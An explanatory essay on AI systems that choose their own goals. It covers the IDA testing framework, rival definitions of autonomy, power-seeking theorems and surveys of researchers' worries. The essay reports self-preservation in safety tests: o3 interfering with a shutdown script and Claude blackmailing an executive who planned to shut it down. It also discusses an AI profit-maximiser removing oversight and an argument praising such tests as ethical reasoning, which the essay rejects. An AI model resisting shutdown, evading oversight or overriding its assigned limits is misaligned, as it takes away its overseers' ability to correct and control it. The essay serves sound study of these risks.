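# Why autonomy over goals worries people most, and how it can be tested

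## What it means for a system to set its own goals

In artificial intelligence and robotics, autonomy usually means a machine's ability to operate without human guidance. This can include choosing how to reach a goal and choosing the goal itself. A delivery drone that picks its own route to an address chooses how to reach a goal that a person gave it. If the drone also picked the address, ruled some streets off limits, or dropped the delivery for another errand, it would be choosing part of the goal as well.

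In *Trustworthy Autonomy*, Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) made this distinction in a form meant for testing. They worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit that runs three federally funded research centres, and wrote for the people who test and evaluate equipment for the US Department of Defense. They called freedom over goals "executive autonomy" and remarked in passing that it often, and rightly, concerns people the most.

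### A definition for testers

Testers had trouble partly because nobody could agree which systems were in question. When the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center asked acquisition programmes to report whether they involved AI, it received no replies, although it had itself counted several hundred that did. Porter and colleagues say budgets or politics may explain some of the silence, but they also fault the definitions used at the time, which relied on contested words such as "intelligent" and left out many systems that would be hard to test.

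The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, separates autonomous from semi-autonomous systems by the degree of human supervision. For testers, this puts the decision about supervision too early, because how closely people should supervise a machine depends on how far they can trust it, which they don't know before the tests. Supervision also affects what testers can learn. They learn little about how the machine behaves on its own if an operator steps in, but without an operator they can't find out whether one could have intervened successfully.

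The IDA definition is based on what a system can do, rather than what it should do in its planned use. It covers anything that makes decisions from information about its surroundings, within the constraints of a specific task. "Decision" here means selection among alternatives and doesn't imply awareness. The definition is broad enough to include a landmine, which the IDA paper accepts, and the paper makes no claim that the systems it covers are "truly" AI or autonomous.

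### States, procedures and goals

To say which decisions matter, they borrowed the problem space hypothesis, a theory of problem solving that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon published in 1972. An agent working on a task starts in an initial state and tries to reach a goal state. A state is a description of the situation, and a procedure is whatever moves the situation from one state to another. Even waiting is a procedure, since time passes and other agents act. (Newell and Simon called procedures "operators", but that word already has a meaning in the military.) The states and procedures that could arise in the task make up the problem space.

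No agent works with the whole state space. An airline pilot might track altitude, airspeed and angle of attack but ignore the rotation of the earth, so the pilot's picture of the state is compressed and imperfect. Goals take several forms. A complex problem may require a series of intermediate goals, and assigning these is one way to describe planning. An agent may also have states to avoid, which constrain its path. The IDA paper calls all of these "goals" for simplicity.

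Getting through a problem space takes a loop of three steps: having a goal, representing the current state, and selecting a procedure that leads toward the goal. Either a person or the machine can do each step, and the three kinds of autonomy correspond to the three steps.

A system has *executive autonomy* if it assigns itself goals or can change how it values the states along the way. Its decisions take the form of "should" statements, such as "I should turn left at the next street" or "I should avoid hitting pedestrians". The left turn is a state to reach, while avoiding pedestrians limits every state the car passes through.

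*Perceptual autonomy* is the freedom to decide what the current situation is. A machine might receive the angle of a person's gaze and the width of their pupils, and reduce these to a single fact, whether the person is looking at it. Most machine-learning classifiers make "is" decisions like this.

*Procedural autonomy* is the freedom to choose what to do next. An autopilot needs only this kind of autonomy to hold an airspeed and altitude that someone else chose.

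Porter and colleagues warn against reading these kinds of autonomy as rungs on a ladder. OpenAI Five, a program that OpenAI trained to play the video game Dota 2, managed a very complex task. But if its training rewarded only winning, it may have made only moment-to-moment procedural decisions. Another program might set itself the sub-goal of taking an outpost on the north side and judge its moves by that. In that case, only the second program would have executive autonomy, regardless of which played better. OpenAI Five's case is uncertain because what a network was rewarded for does not by itself show whether it has formed something inside that works like a sub-goal.

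### The minefield robot

The IDA paper uses the example of a robot that clears a minefield. A person gives the order, and the mission breaks down into choosing a path to clear, identifying which objects are mines, and disarming them. The robot could be free to choose the path and identify the mines, but not to decide whether to remove one. Perhaps it cannot assess the risk of collateral damage, so the plan for its use leaves that judgement to a person.

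Whether a robot is autonomous depends on the task, so Porter and colleagues define autonomy for a particular task. They advise testers to list the decisions that a system makes instead of calling it "partially autonomous". They reserve "fully autonomous" for a system that has all three kinds of autonomy for the task.

Sorting objects into mines and harmless scrap is clearly perceptual, but choosing a path is harder to classify. If the robot only steers from one metre to the next toward the far side, its choices are procedural. If it first decides to clear the northern lane, then judges each move by whether it helps clear that lane, it has set a sub-goal and has some executive autonomy. Whether to disarm a given mine is a "should" decision, which a person makes in this example.

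The robot lacks freedom over disarming because of the plan for its use, but the definition was supposed to leave out what a system "should do". A robot with a working disarming tool and an instruction to wait for permission *can* disarm mines, unless its machinery blocks the action. A tester who applied the capability definition literally would list disarming among the decisions the robot can make, and would want to test it.

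### Three strengths of goal-setting

By this definition, executive autonomy covers sub-goals, limits and the goal itself. These seem worth separating, since a system could have freedom over only one of them.

Choosing sub-goals within a mission is the weakest form of goal-setting. The robot decides to clear the northern lane before the southern one, but only as part of clearing the field. If an officer calls off the mission, the robot no longer has a reason to clear the lane. The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi states the principle in a lecture on goals, saying that the value of means derives from the value of their ends (Castelfranchi (2011), in *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*). A sub-goal can still be a bad choice, but people can judge it by whether it serves the mission.

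A system goes further when it chooses or reweights its own limits. Suppose the officer orders the robot to stay ten metres from any building and to finish by dusk. A robot that can trade one requirement against the other might move to within eight metres of a building to finish on time. Moving closer helps clear the field, so we can't rule it out by asking whether it serves the mission. The ten-metre rule protected something that the mission doesn't include. In Newell and Simon's terms, the robot has changed how it values the states along its path.

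In the strongest form, a system chooses or revises its top-level goal, which its other goals serve. For example, the robot stops clearing mines and starts mapping the nearby village as an end in itself. Its sub-goals can then no longer be judged by whether they help carry out the officer's order, because the robot has replaced the goal they served.

A vague order can make these boundaries unclear. "Make the field safe" doesn't specify whether to clear the field or fence it off, or how much damage to the crops is acceptable. A robot that decides these things itself is choosing limits that nobody decided to let it choose.

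In 2020, Porter and colleagues expected systems to have only the weakest form of executive autonomy for the foreseeable future. People would very likely supply the higher-level goals, and systems would set only sub-goals within a well-defined mission. Most machine learning at the time had no executive autonomy, they wrote, because designers chose the goals and training taught the system only to select procedures.

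That remark about machine learning is now dated. In the agents of 2025 and 2026, a large language model does the planning and operates other software, and sub-goaling is now almost part of the meaning of "agent". *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying such agents, includes forming multi-step plans in its definition. It places the agent system OpenClaw as high as the fourth of five levels, at which an agent breaks down a complex goal and carries it out from start to finish.

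The prediction about higher-level goals has held up better, at least as a description of how people design these systems. In the *ASTELD* definition, the plans serve goals that the user specifies. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a framework for supply chains, leaves ownership of the goal with a person at every level. As the levels rise, the agent takes on executing tasks, then forming them, then breaking down the goal, and, at the top two levels, interpreting it. Ferreira (2026) observes in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* that most current agents still wait for an outside trigger, such as a request, an event or a schedule. All three works propose frameworks, so they are good evidence of what designers intend but rather poor evidence of which goals an agent acts on once it is running.

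It is least clear who sets an agent's limits. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) sorts agents by what an organisation authorises them to do. At its fourth level, people still formally set the goals and constraints but no longer supervise the steps. The paper predicts that failures at this level will come more often from errors in design or specification than from mistakes in execution. A missing constraint is a design or specification error, and an unsupervised agent that encounters one will in effect set that limit itself.

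People also cannot count on the agent to stop and ask. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) uses Mirsky's six-level scale, on which a level 2 agent carries out well-defined sub-tasks and a level 3 agent also recognises when a situation exceeds its competence and hands control to a person. The language-model agents in that study fell below level 3, because although they might get stuck and wait, they did not monitor the limits of their competence and hand over control when appropriate.

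Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) assert in one sentence of their position paper, *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, that researchers have recently observed agents modifying their goals, and they cite experiments by Meinke and colleagues on frontier models. "Modifying" could mean anything from setting an instruction aside to adopting a new goal, and the assertion falls well short of showing that agents in ordinary use choose their own top-level goals.

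### Rival definitions

Suppose the officer orders the robot to clear a field and then walks away. The robot chooses its lanes and the order it clears them in. Nobody watches, but the officer can recall it by radio at any moment. Researchers disagree about whether such a machine is autonomous, mostly because they are measuring different things.

One tradition reserves the word "autonomous" for systems that generate their own goals, so a robot that pursues a goal it was given does not qualify. Totschnig's *Fully autonomous AI* points out that engineers call a machine autonomous if it can choose the right action without human intervention, and assume its goal is fixed. Philosophers since Kant have meant something stronger, the capacity to give oneself the law, which is also what the word's Greek roots suggest. Totschnig calls this "full autonomy" and argues that an artificial agent could in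 principle have it, but does not claim that anyone can build one today.

Totschnig argues against a view he finds in Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Omohundro and others, that an agent cannot rationally change its final goal because the change would be counterproductive by the standard of the goal it already has. He replies that this view relies on questionable assumptions about goals and values, and that an AI that develops a general understanding of the world and of itself, as human beings do, may very well come to change its final goal. The dispute seems to depend on whether a final goal stays fixed while everything else the agent represents changes. If it does, the argument that changing the goal would be counterproductive is hard to refute.

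Computer scientists have had a similar dispute. *Autonomy*, by Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe, distinguishes independence from others, which comes in degrees, from the ability to generate one's own goals, which in principle an agent either has or lacks. It treats the second as the defining feature of autonomy. In this account, goals come from motivations, which do not themselves describe a state of affairs to bring about. Greed, for example, is a motivation that may generate the goal of robbing a bank. Without motivations, every agent would need another agent to give it a goal, and so on without end.

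But Luck and colleagues treat motivations as something like innate, which makes the all-or-nothing line less sharp than it looks. If a designer builds curiosity into the minefield robot and the robot then forms the goal of mapping the village, the robot has set its own goal, but from a motivation the designer gave it. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) still uses their idea of self-generated goals as part of what it varies when it varies an AI's autonomy.

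Adewumi and colleagues describe Bernard Zeigler's three levels of autonomy from 1990. A system on the first level achieves set objectives, one on the second adapts to changes in its environment, and one on the third develops its own objectives. The officer's robot probably belongs on the second level, but it is hard to be certain because the northern lane is in some sense an objective that the robot developed, and the scale has no separate place for sub-goals. Adewumi and colleagues define fully autonomous AI as a system on the third level *without* responsible human oversight, so their definition depends on what people do as well as on what the system can do.

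The phrase "executive autonomy" can mislead anyone reading across these literatures, because an earlier usage is nearly the reverse of the IDA's. *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (Castelfranchi, 1995) uses it to mean freedom in how an agent carries out a goal, and contrasts it with "motivational autonomy", which means having goals of its own. Castelfranchi would grant the robot executive autonomy because it chooses only means, and Porter and colleagues would grant it because some of those means are sub-goals. Both treat autonomy as relative. For Castelfranchi, an agent is autonomous from somebody, with respect to a given goal, in a given context, which is close to defining autonomy task by task.

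More recent scales often measure autonomy by the user's involvement. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a 2025 essay by Feng and colleagues, defines autonomy as the extent to which designers build an agent to act without user involvement. Its five levels are named for the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The operator does the long-term planning even if the agent could do it, the collaborator shares it, and the consultant comments on the agent's plan. The minefield robot ranks near the top of this scale because nobody watches it.

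Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, which helps a developer who wants to restrain a capable agent. Their scale is less useful for identifying systems that set their own goals. A machine that never sets a sub-goal can reach the highest level if people leave it alone, while one that sets many ranks lower if it has to ask before each action. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, avoid this problem by rating autonomy and goal complexity separately. Their autonomy scale measures oversight, from complete dependence on a person to acting without any control. Their goal complexity scale runs from pursuing a single goal directly, through breaking a goal into sub-goals, to generating goal structures "in an unbounded way" and interpreting underspecified objectives. Evaluations do not yet reflect such distinctions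 well. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of these schemes, notes that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which score how well an agent performs.

Ferreira argues that an agent is autonomous if no one holds a mandate over it, regardless of where its goals came from. A mandate is a revocable authorisation from which the agent's behaviour on someone's behalf originates. An agent whose maker wrote all its goals but kept no authority over their pursuit is therefore autonomous. A self-driving car is "delegated", because its owner sets the destination and can override the trip. The minefield robot is also delegated, because the officer gave it the task and can withdraw it. Owning a machine or being able to shut it down does not by itself amount to a mandate.

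This rule focuses on who has to answer for the robot, which may be the right focus for law and governance. It is less useful to a tester, because the robot's classification stays the same when its goal changes. If the robot abandons the mines to map the village while the officer's mandate still stands, it is still a delegated agent under Ferreira's rule, and the mapping counts as a violation of its authority.

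## Arguments that goal-setting is the most dangerous kind of autonomy

Porter and colleagues write that executive autonomy often, and rightly, concerns people the most. They give one brief example, a machine that decides "I should shoot this person", and don't argue the point further. The example is alarming, but it combines several decisions. Before shooting someone, the machine must decide that the shape in front of it is a person, and perhaps that the person is an enemy. If a commander has already ordered it to shoot every enemy in the area, deciding that this person is an enemy determines whether it shoots, so the fatal decision is an "is" decision. The example involves executive autonomy only if the machine still has some freedom over whether to shoot.

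So the case for worrying about goals in particular has to rest on other arguments, of which there are at least four. Each depends on goals differing in some way from perceptions and actions, and whether they really do should be checked in each case.

### Competence in pursuit of the wrong goal

Suppose the minefield robot has the right goal but makes a wrong move, such as driving into a ditch. The field stays uncleared, the robot detects that it is no nearer the far side, and it tries something else or waits for someone to fetch it. A wrong action can usually be caught and corrected this way, because the robot can check its progress against the goal. If instead the goal is wrong and the moves are excellent, the robot's own records show no error, and every improvement in its skill takes it to the wrong place sooner. If both premises hold, mistakes about goals do more harm than mistakes about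 actions, and the difference grows as systems improve.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) quotes an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within hours it has read the medical literature, and within weeks it has induced tumours in every living person, because mass trials are the fastest way to find a cure. People chose the top-level goal, and it was a good one, but the system was free to set its own sub-goals and limits, and it left out a limit that nobody had thought to state. Porter and colleagues note in passing that many stories about bad machine decisions turn out to be about programmers who didn't spell out the "common sense" goals that people take for granted.

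The cases that researchers have observed are much smaller. In one, they trained an agent to open chests with keys, and collecting keys became a goal too. Where keys were plentiful, it gathered them and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to harvest trees in places with many trees, and it chopped them down as fast as it could in new places too, until none were left. Both are examples of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains competent in new conditions but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

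Thorstad replies that many of these examples rely on very simple systems. A language model trained on text from nearly every field of knowledge can explain why it would be a mistake to hoard keys and ignore chests. He also tried Russell's case on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he describes as far from the best. He asked it to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours. Its answer was no, for the obvious moral reasons.

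That is decent evidence that such a model understands what people mean by an instruction, but weaker evidence about what it would do in the middle of a long task, when nobody has just asked it whether an atrocity is acceptable. *Moral Responsibility or Obedience* (Boland, 2025) recounts a test in which Palisade Research gave OpenAI's o3 a series of maths problems and warned it that the computer would shut down when o3 asked for the next one. In seven of 100 runs, o3 interfered with the shutdown script or command, and it presumably understood the warning, since it knew what to interfere with.

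The premise about wrong actions is also weaker than it looks. A wrong action defeats itself harmlessly only if there is a chance to try again. If the robot mistakes a live mine for scrap and drives over it, the mistake becomes clear too late to help anyone nearby. The argument works best for systems that act many times and can recover from most of their errors, which is often not true of weapons.

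### Who answers for a "should" decision

Another argument concerns responsibility, and its best-known version comes from the philosopher Robert Sparrow's 2007 paper "Killer Robots". Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender, and asked who would be to blame. Neither the programmers nor the commander who sent the aircraft could have predicted its choice. The aircraft can't plausibly be blamed either, because nobody can punish it in any sense that matters. Sparrow argued that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths, and concluded that using such weapons would be unethical. Philosophers call this lack of anyone to hold responsible a *responsibility gap*.

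The same reasoning appears in more general work on AI. Boland quotes Anetta Jedličková, who writes that as autonomy grows, developers and users have less control, so it becomes harder to assign them moral responsibility. She adds that blaming the system is beside the point because it lacks consciousness. Boland calls this a category mistake because a system's actions need ethical guidance and evaluation whether or not it is conscious. That is true, but evaluating a system's actions doesn't make anyone responsible for them, just as engineers can evaluate a collapsed bridge without holding the bridge responsible.

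A better reply is that the commander is responsible for choosing to send out a machine whose behaviour nobody could predict. We similarly hold people responsible for keeping dangerous animals. Sparrow considered this argument and thought it unfair to the commander once the machine really does choose its own targets. How unfair it is seems to depend on what the commander knew and whether he was free to refuse the weapon.

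Another problem with using this argument against executive autonomy in particular is that the responsibility gap opens wherever people lose foresight and control. Totschnig describes the purpose of an autonomous weapon as neutralising all and only the enemy combatants in a chosen area, and people fixed that purpose. If the weapon mistakes a farmer with a rake for a rifleman, the commander was no better placed to foresee that perceptual error than a bad choice of goal. Letting the weapon decide what should be done adds a narrower problem. In the farmer's case, we can ask whoever decided that combatants should be shot to justify that rule, but we would have nobody to ask if the weapon had made the rule itself.

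*Meaningful human control* is the usual name for what would prevent such a gap. It requires more than a person's presence, since an operator who presses "approve" every time a light comes on controls very little. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it in 2018. The "tracking" condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. The "tracing" condition requires that what the system does can be traced back to at least one person who understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for it. Noel Sharkey's version, written for weapons, is more practical. Adewumi and colleagues report that his version includes keeping the power to suspend an attack. They also report that Christof Heyns would extend meaningful human control to AI generally.

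Suppose an officer watches the minefield robot on a screen with a finger on the recall button, and the robot moves to within eight metres of a building in order to finish by dusk. The officer can suspend the operation and is in charge by any ordinary description. But the tracking condition still fails, because the robot's choice didn't respond to the reason for the ten-metre rule, which was perhaps to protect people inside the building. A robot that only chooses which lane to clear first could satisfy both conditions with nobody watching.

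### Losing the standard of success

Totschnig points out that engineers assume a machine has a fixed goal and judge its actions against that goal. Porter and colleagues similarly call a decision appropriate if it advances the full set of goals relevant to the mission. This suggests a third argument. People judge a system's success by its goal, so a system that chooses its goal also chooses the standard. A robot that has taken up mapping the village can report complete success, and the report is correct when judged by that goal.

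The obvious reply is that the officer still has the original order. By that standard the robot plainly failed, because it mapped the village instead of clearing the field. So when a system openly abandons its top-level goal, people can still judge it against that goal and may even find the fault quickly.

The argument is more convincing about sub-goals and limits, for which people often had no standard. Nobody told the robot which lane to clear first or how much damage to the crops was acceptable. The mission's result is a poor guide to whether the robot chose well, because a mission can fail when the robot pursues a sensible sub-goal clumsily, and an early choice can rule out better ones later.

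Porter and colleagues compare the problem with a driving test. An examiner can pass a sixteen-year-old after a short drive because the examiner can assume much about the candidate, including reasonable high-level goals ("Don't die" is their example). The examiner then checks whether the risks the teenager takes on the road fit those goals. The examiner can't assume that a self-driving car has such goals, so someone has to write down and test the standard that people mostly leave unstated when they judge one another.

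### Sub-goals that many goals share

The most ambitious argument is that a system's particular goal may not matter very much. Stephen Omohundro argued in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) that advanced goal-seeking systems will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers counteract the tendency, since both help with nearly any goal. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version, the *instrumental convergence thesis*, many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain intermediate goals because achieving them would raise an agent's chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations.

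One argument is that a system free to choose its own sub-goals will try to stay in operation and gain resources, because both help with almost any goal. Giving it a harmless top-level goal would then be little protection. A robot told to clear a minefield, for example, can't do so if somebody switches it off, so it would have a reason to prevent that.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a formal version of part of this argument. It uses Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model in which an agent moves between states and collects a numerical reward in each, set by a reward function. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

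A small example shows what they count. Suppose the robot stands at the gate of the field. It can switch itself off for good, or it can stay on and then go to the north end or the south end, where it remains. Suppose also that only the reward of the final state matters in the long run. Give the three final states the rewards 3, 2 and 1. There are six ways to do it:

| Off | North | South | Best choice at the gate |
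|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | switch off |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | switch off |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | stay on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | stay on |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | stay on |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | stay on |

Staying on is best in four of the six rows, and switching off is best in two. Swapping the rewards of Off and North in either row where switching off is best gives a row where staying on is best. This matches the two Off rows with the two North rows and leaves two more rows, in which South is best. If the robot had a hundred places to go instead of two, staying on would be best in 100 of every 101 arrangements of the rewards.

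Turner and colleagues prove that this kind of pairing works for any reward function if the environment has the right symmetry. Roughly, the long-run outcomes available after one action must include a relabelled copy of those available after another. By "most" reward functions favouring the first action, they mean that among all rearrangements of any given reward function, at least as many favour the first action as favour the second. Models of this kind often represent shutdown as a single state with no exit, so fewer rearrangements tend to favour shutdown than favour avoiding it.

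They also define power, as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *s* is the agent's current state, and each step into the future multiplies a reward's weight by γ, a number between 0 and 1. *V*\* is the most reward the agent can collect from *s*, and E is the average over the reward functions it might have. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for the current state, and the fraction stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is drawn at random between 0 and 1, a robot that has switched itself off has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A robot that can still choose between two final states has a power of 2/3 as γ approaches 1, the average of the larger of two draws.

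More power doesn't always make an action more likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues construct a case in which one route has a power of 3/4 and another has 2/3, yet the route with less power is twice as likely to be optimal. The route with more power gives access to an extra outcome, but for most reward functions it is a detour.

The theorem in "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" covers optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, while real tasks are often partly hidden and learned policies are rarely optimal. The paper only conjectures that the argument extends from avoiding shutdown to amassing resources at other agents' expense, and it states that its results do not prove that superintelligent systems would seek power.

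#### What the critics dispute

Thorstad points out that Bostrom's thesis combines two separate claims, that power would help many agents achieve their goals and that many agents will pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Concluding that humanity would end requires the still stronger claim that many agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. He argues that the theorem doesn't establish this. In the theorem's technical sense, an agent seeks power when it puts itself in a better position to achieve its goals, and those goals could be to benefit humanity or save the whales.

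Thorstad also objects to predicting behaviour by counting states. Suppose the robot's single Off state is replaced with ten idle states, all connected to one another but with no way back to the field. In each of them the robot does something harmless, such as counting sheep. Thorstad calls such a region Dreamland. Ten of the twelve final states are now idle, so retiring to Dreamland is best in ten of every twelve arrangements. If the count is a good guide to behaviour, designers can make a system safe by adding a Dreamland. If a sophisticated agent would instead see the ten idle states as much the same and value them alike, then the number of states was never a good guide, and the fact that shutdown is a single state doesn't show much either. Thorstad has some sympathy with this second answer, which seems right.

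Thorstad's other objection may be more damaging. The robot has one row of the table, and it didn't get that row by shuffling. Thorstad imagines that he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would give him a robber's values, but that doesn't mean he could easily have had them. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more arrangements that favour crime without making him much more likely to commit a crime. The risk depends on which arrangements training is likely to produce, and the theorem doesn't model training.

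According to Thorstad, Dmitri Gallow finds that superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open, but that disempowering people might not help them do this, since it would leave them with fewer others to interact with. Gallow also argues that one can't show that agents will seek power in any troubling sense without assuming more about what they want.

Turner and colleagues anticipated some of these objections. They note that their count gives every arrangement equal weight, although some may be more likely in practice. They also note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage bad power-seeking. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which includes the theorem, extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones. This helps with the complaint that no real system is optimal,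 but it may not help with Thorstad's, because one still has to know which goals training tends to produce.

Thorstad argues against the claim that AI will permanently disempower humanity, but a tester can worry about much smaller failures. A robot that ignores its recall signal for an hour to finish a lane has pursued continued operation as a sub-goal, and someone could die as a result. His argument doesn't show that such a failure is unlikely. It only requires a system to weigh its task a little too heavily against an instruction to stop, which could also describe o3 in its seven runs.

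The theorem is also hard to use as an argument against goal-setting in particular, because it concerns which actions are optimal and holds whether or not the agent represents anything like a sub-goal. In Pac-Man, one of Turner and colleagues' examples, most reward functions favour avoiding the ghosts that end the game. A program could learn to do that one move at a time, with only procedural autonomy. Executive autonomy makes it easier for a system to pursue survival deliberately and by new means, but the incentive to survive doesn't depend on it.

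### Is it really the most dangerous?

Porter and colleagues warned against ranking the three kinds of autonomy by either complexity or risk. They wrote that executive autonomy typically carries significant risk in military tasks, but that a perceptual error, such as misidentifying a target, may carry as much or more. For example, a landmine has only perceptual autonomy under their definition. It sets no goals, and the worry is whether it can distinguish a valid target from anyone else who steps on it.

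Others also see danger at lower levels of autonomy. Adewumi and colleagues oppose full autonomy, but they also hold that weapons that merely adapt to their surroundings would be enough of an existential threat if nobody responsible oversaw them. In a chapter on autonomy for the *Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*, Michael Wheeler describes the systems to which people are already handing control, such as self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, as arguably a more pressing concern than a superintelligence that generates its own goals.

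Part of the disagreement is over what "most dangerous" means. If it means doing the most harm now, perceptual errors and badly chosen metrics are strong candidates. If it means how bad things could get before anyone noticed, the case for goal-setting is stronger, because a system with a wrong goal can do everything else well. Porter and colleagues were describing what concerns people, which surveys can test, and their remark is compatible with either meaning.

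The argument from competence assumes that a system keeps its wrong goal, but Totschnig doubts that goals are fixed. If an AI with a general understanding of the world might change its final goal, it might grow out of a bad one. Boland finds this encouraging and wants people to cultivate AI systems' capacity to revise their goals. But a system with that capacity could also abandon a good goal. Totschnig's argument that goals can change doesn't show which way they would change, and he himself asks what confidence we could have that the law such a system gives itself would include respect for human beings.

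The most direct challenge comes from people who think obedience is the greater danger. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025) illustrates this with HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which follows the logic of its mission to the point of killing the crew. The commentary compares AI systems to genies that grant exactly what people ask for. Its examples include trading algorithms that set off a market crash while optimising for speed and profit, and a YouTube recommender that promoted controversy and misinformation because these increased engagement. It also imagines an AI that is told to maximise a company's profits and decides to get rid of regulatory oversight.

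These cases differ more than the comparison suggests. The recommender, as Brookings describes it, is obedient. People chose a bad measure and the system selected whatever raised it, which required no goal-setting. The profit-maximiser is obedient only about its top-level goal. It chose for itself the sub-goal of removing oversight, and it ignored a limit that its owners would presumably have wanted. In Porter and colleagues' terms, this is executive autonomy going wrong, and so is the genie whenever it picks the terrible means by itself.

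Boland has a purer version of the objection, in which the instruction itself is wrong and refusing is right. He cites the principle from the Nuremberg trials that following orders does not excuse a person who had a moral choice. A system that can only obey offers no protection against a bad order. He also interprets recent safety tests as early signs of ethical reasoning, including one in which Anthropic's Claude, in a fictional company, blackmailed an executive who was about to shut it down. That interpretation is hard to accept, because the four points he quotes from Claude's thinking about accepting the shutdown concern the corporate chain of authority, its mission, American interests and American competitiveness. None of them mentions the executive Claude was about to threaten.

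The objection still holds, even though its example is bad. Suppose the officer orders the minefield robot to clear a lane straight through an occupied house. Only a robot that can set its own limits will refuse, and that same freedom let it move to within eight metres of a building to finish by dusk. The freedom makes the officer's neighbours safer only if the robot chooses limits better than the officer does, and none of these arguments can settle in advance whether it will.

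## What surveys show about the worry

Porter and colleagues cite no survey for their remark that executive autonomy often concerns people the most. Researchers and pollsters have since asked experts and the public many questions about AI, but nobody seems to have asked directly whether people worry more about a machine's freedom over goals than about its freedom over perceptions or actions.

Porter and colleagues compared kinds of autonomy, so their remark could be true even if most people worry more about losing their jobs to AI. Most of the available surveys compare AI with the wrong goals to every other harm that AI might do, which tests a stronger claim than theirs.

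### What AI researchers worry about

AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI venues since 2016. The fourth wave, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, ran in December 2024 and came out in September 2026. The project emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published at any of six venues in 2023, and about 10% replied, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at such venues.

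Respondents judged how much concern various scenarios for the next thirty years deserve. According to Portfolio, 46% thought a powerful AI with badly set goals deserved substantial or extreme concern. The figure was 83% for AI that makes it easier to spread false information, such as deepfakes, and 77% for large-scale manipulation of public opinion. It was between 69% and 72% for growing inequality, authoritarian control of populations, and dangerous groups obtaining powerful tools such as engineered viruses.

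Badly set goals worried nearly half of these researchers, but several other things worried more of them. This kind of question doesn't ask people to rank their concerns, so a researcher can tick "extreme" for both deepfakes and badly set goals without saying which is worse. In the 2023 wave, AI Impacts found that at least a third of participants considered each of the eleven scenarios worthy of substantial or extreme concern.

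The phrase "badly set goals" also covers more than executive autonomy. If an officer gives the minefield robot a careless order and the robot carries it out exactly, the officer, not the robot, set the goal badly. Someone who fears careless designers and someone who fears machines that choose their own aims could give the same answer.

O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, used a question closer to Porter and colleagues' wording. In June and July 2024 they asked authors of recent AI papers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They had invited 99,516 authors and analysed 4,260 responses, of which 3,718 included an answer to this question. The team then sorted the answers into categories by hand. Four worries appear in both surveys in roughly comparable form:

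| Worry | Substantial or extreme concern, December 2024 | The one greatest worry, mid-2024 |
|---|---|---|
| False information | 83% | 8.8% |
| Malicious people using AI | 69–72% (dangerous groups with powerful tools) | 10.6% |
| Inequality | 69–72% | 3.8% |
| Goals or control | 46% (badly set goals) | 4.0% (alignment and control) |

The percentages in the two columns measure different things, but in both surveys about twice as many people were worried about false information as about goals or control. Another 3% of the open answers named existential risk. Even if all of those researchers meant a machine with its own goals, the total would be only about 7%. One respondent, whose answer the team classed under malicious use, dismissed the idea of a rogue machine like HAL 9000 and worried instead about how people deploy much "stupider" AI for their own benefit.

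The open answers also allow a rough test of the narrower claim, about kinds of autonomy. The category closest to a worry about machines that perceive or act badly is "performance", which covers hallucinations and other limits in accuracy and robustness. It received 4.0%, the same as alignment and control. This tie is weak evidence because the categories don't match the IDA's distinctions. For example, the sample answer for alignment and control is about "making increasingly high-stakes decisions using AI" without knowing whether it is aligned with our interests, which could describe a bank using a classifier that never sets a goal.

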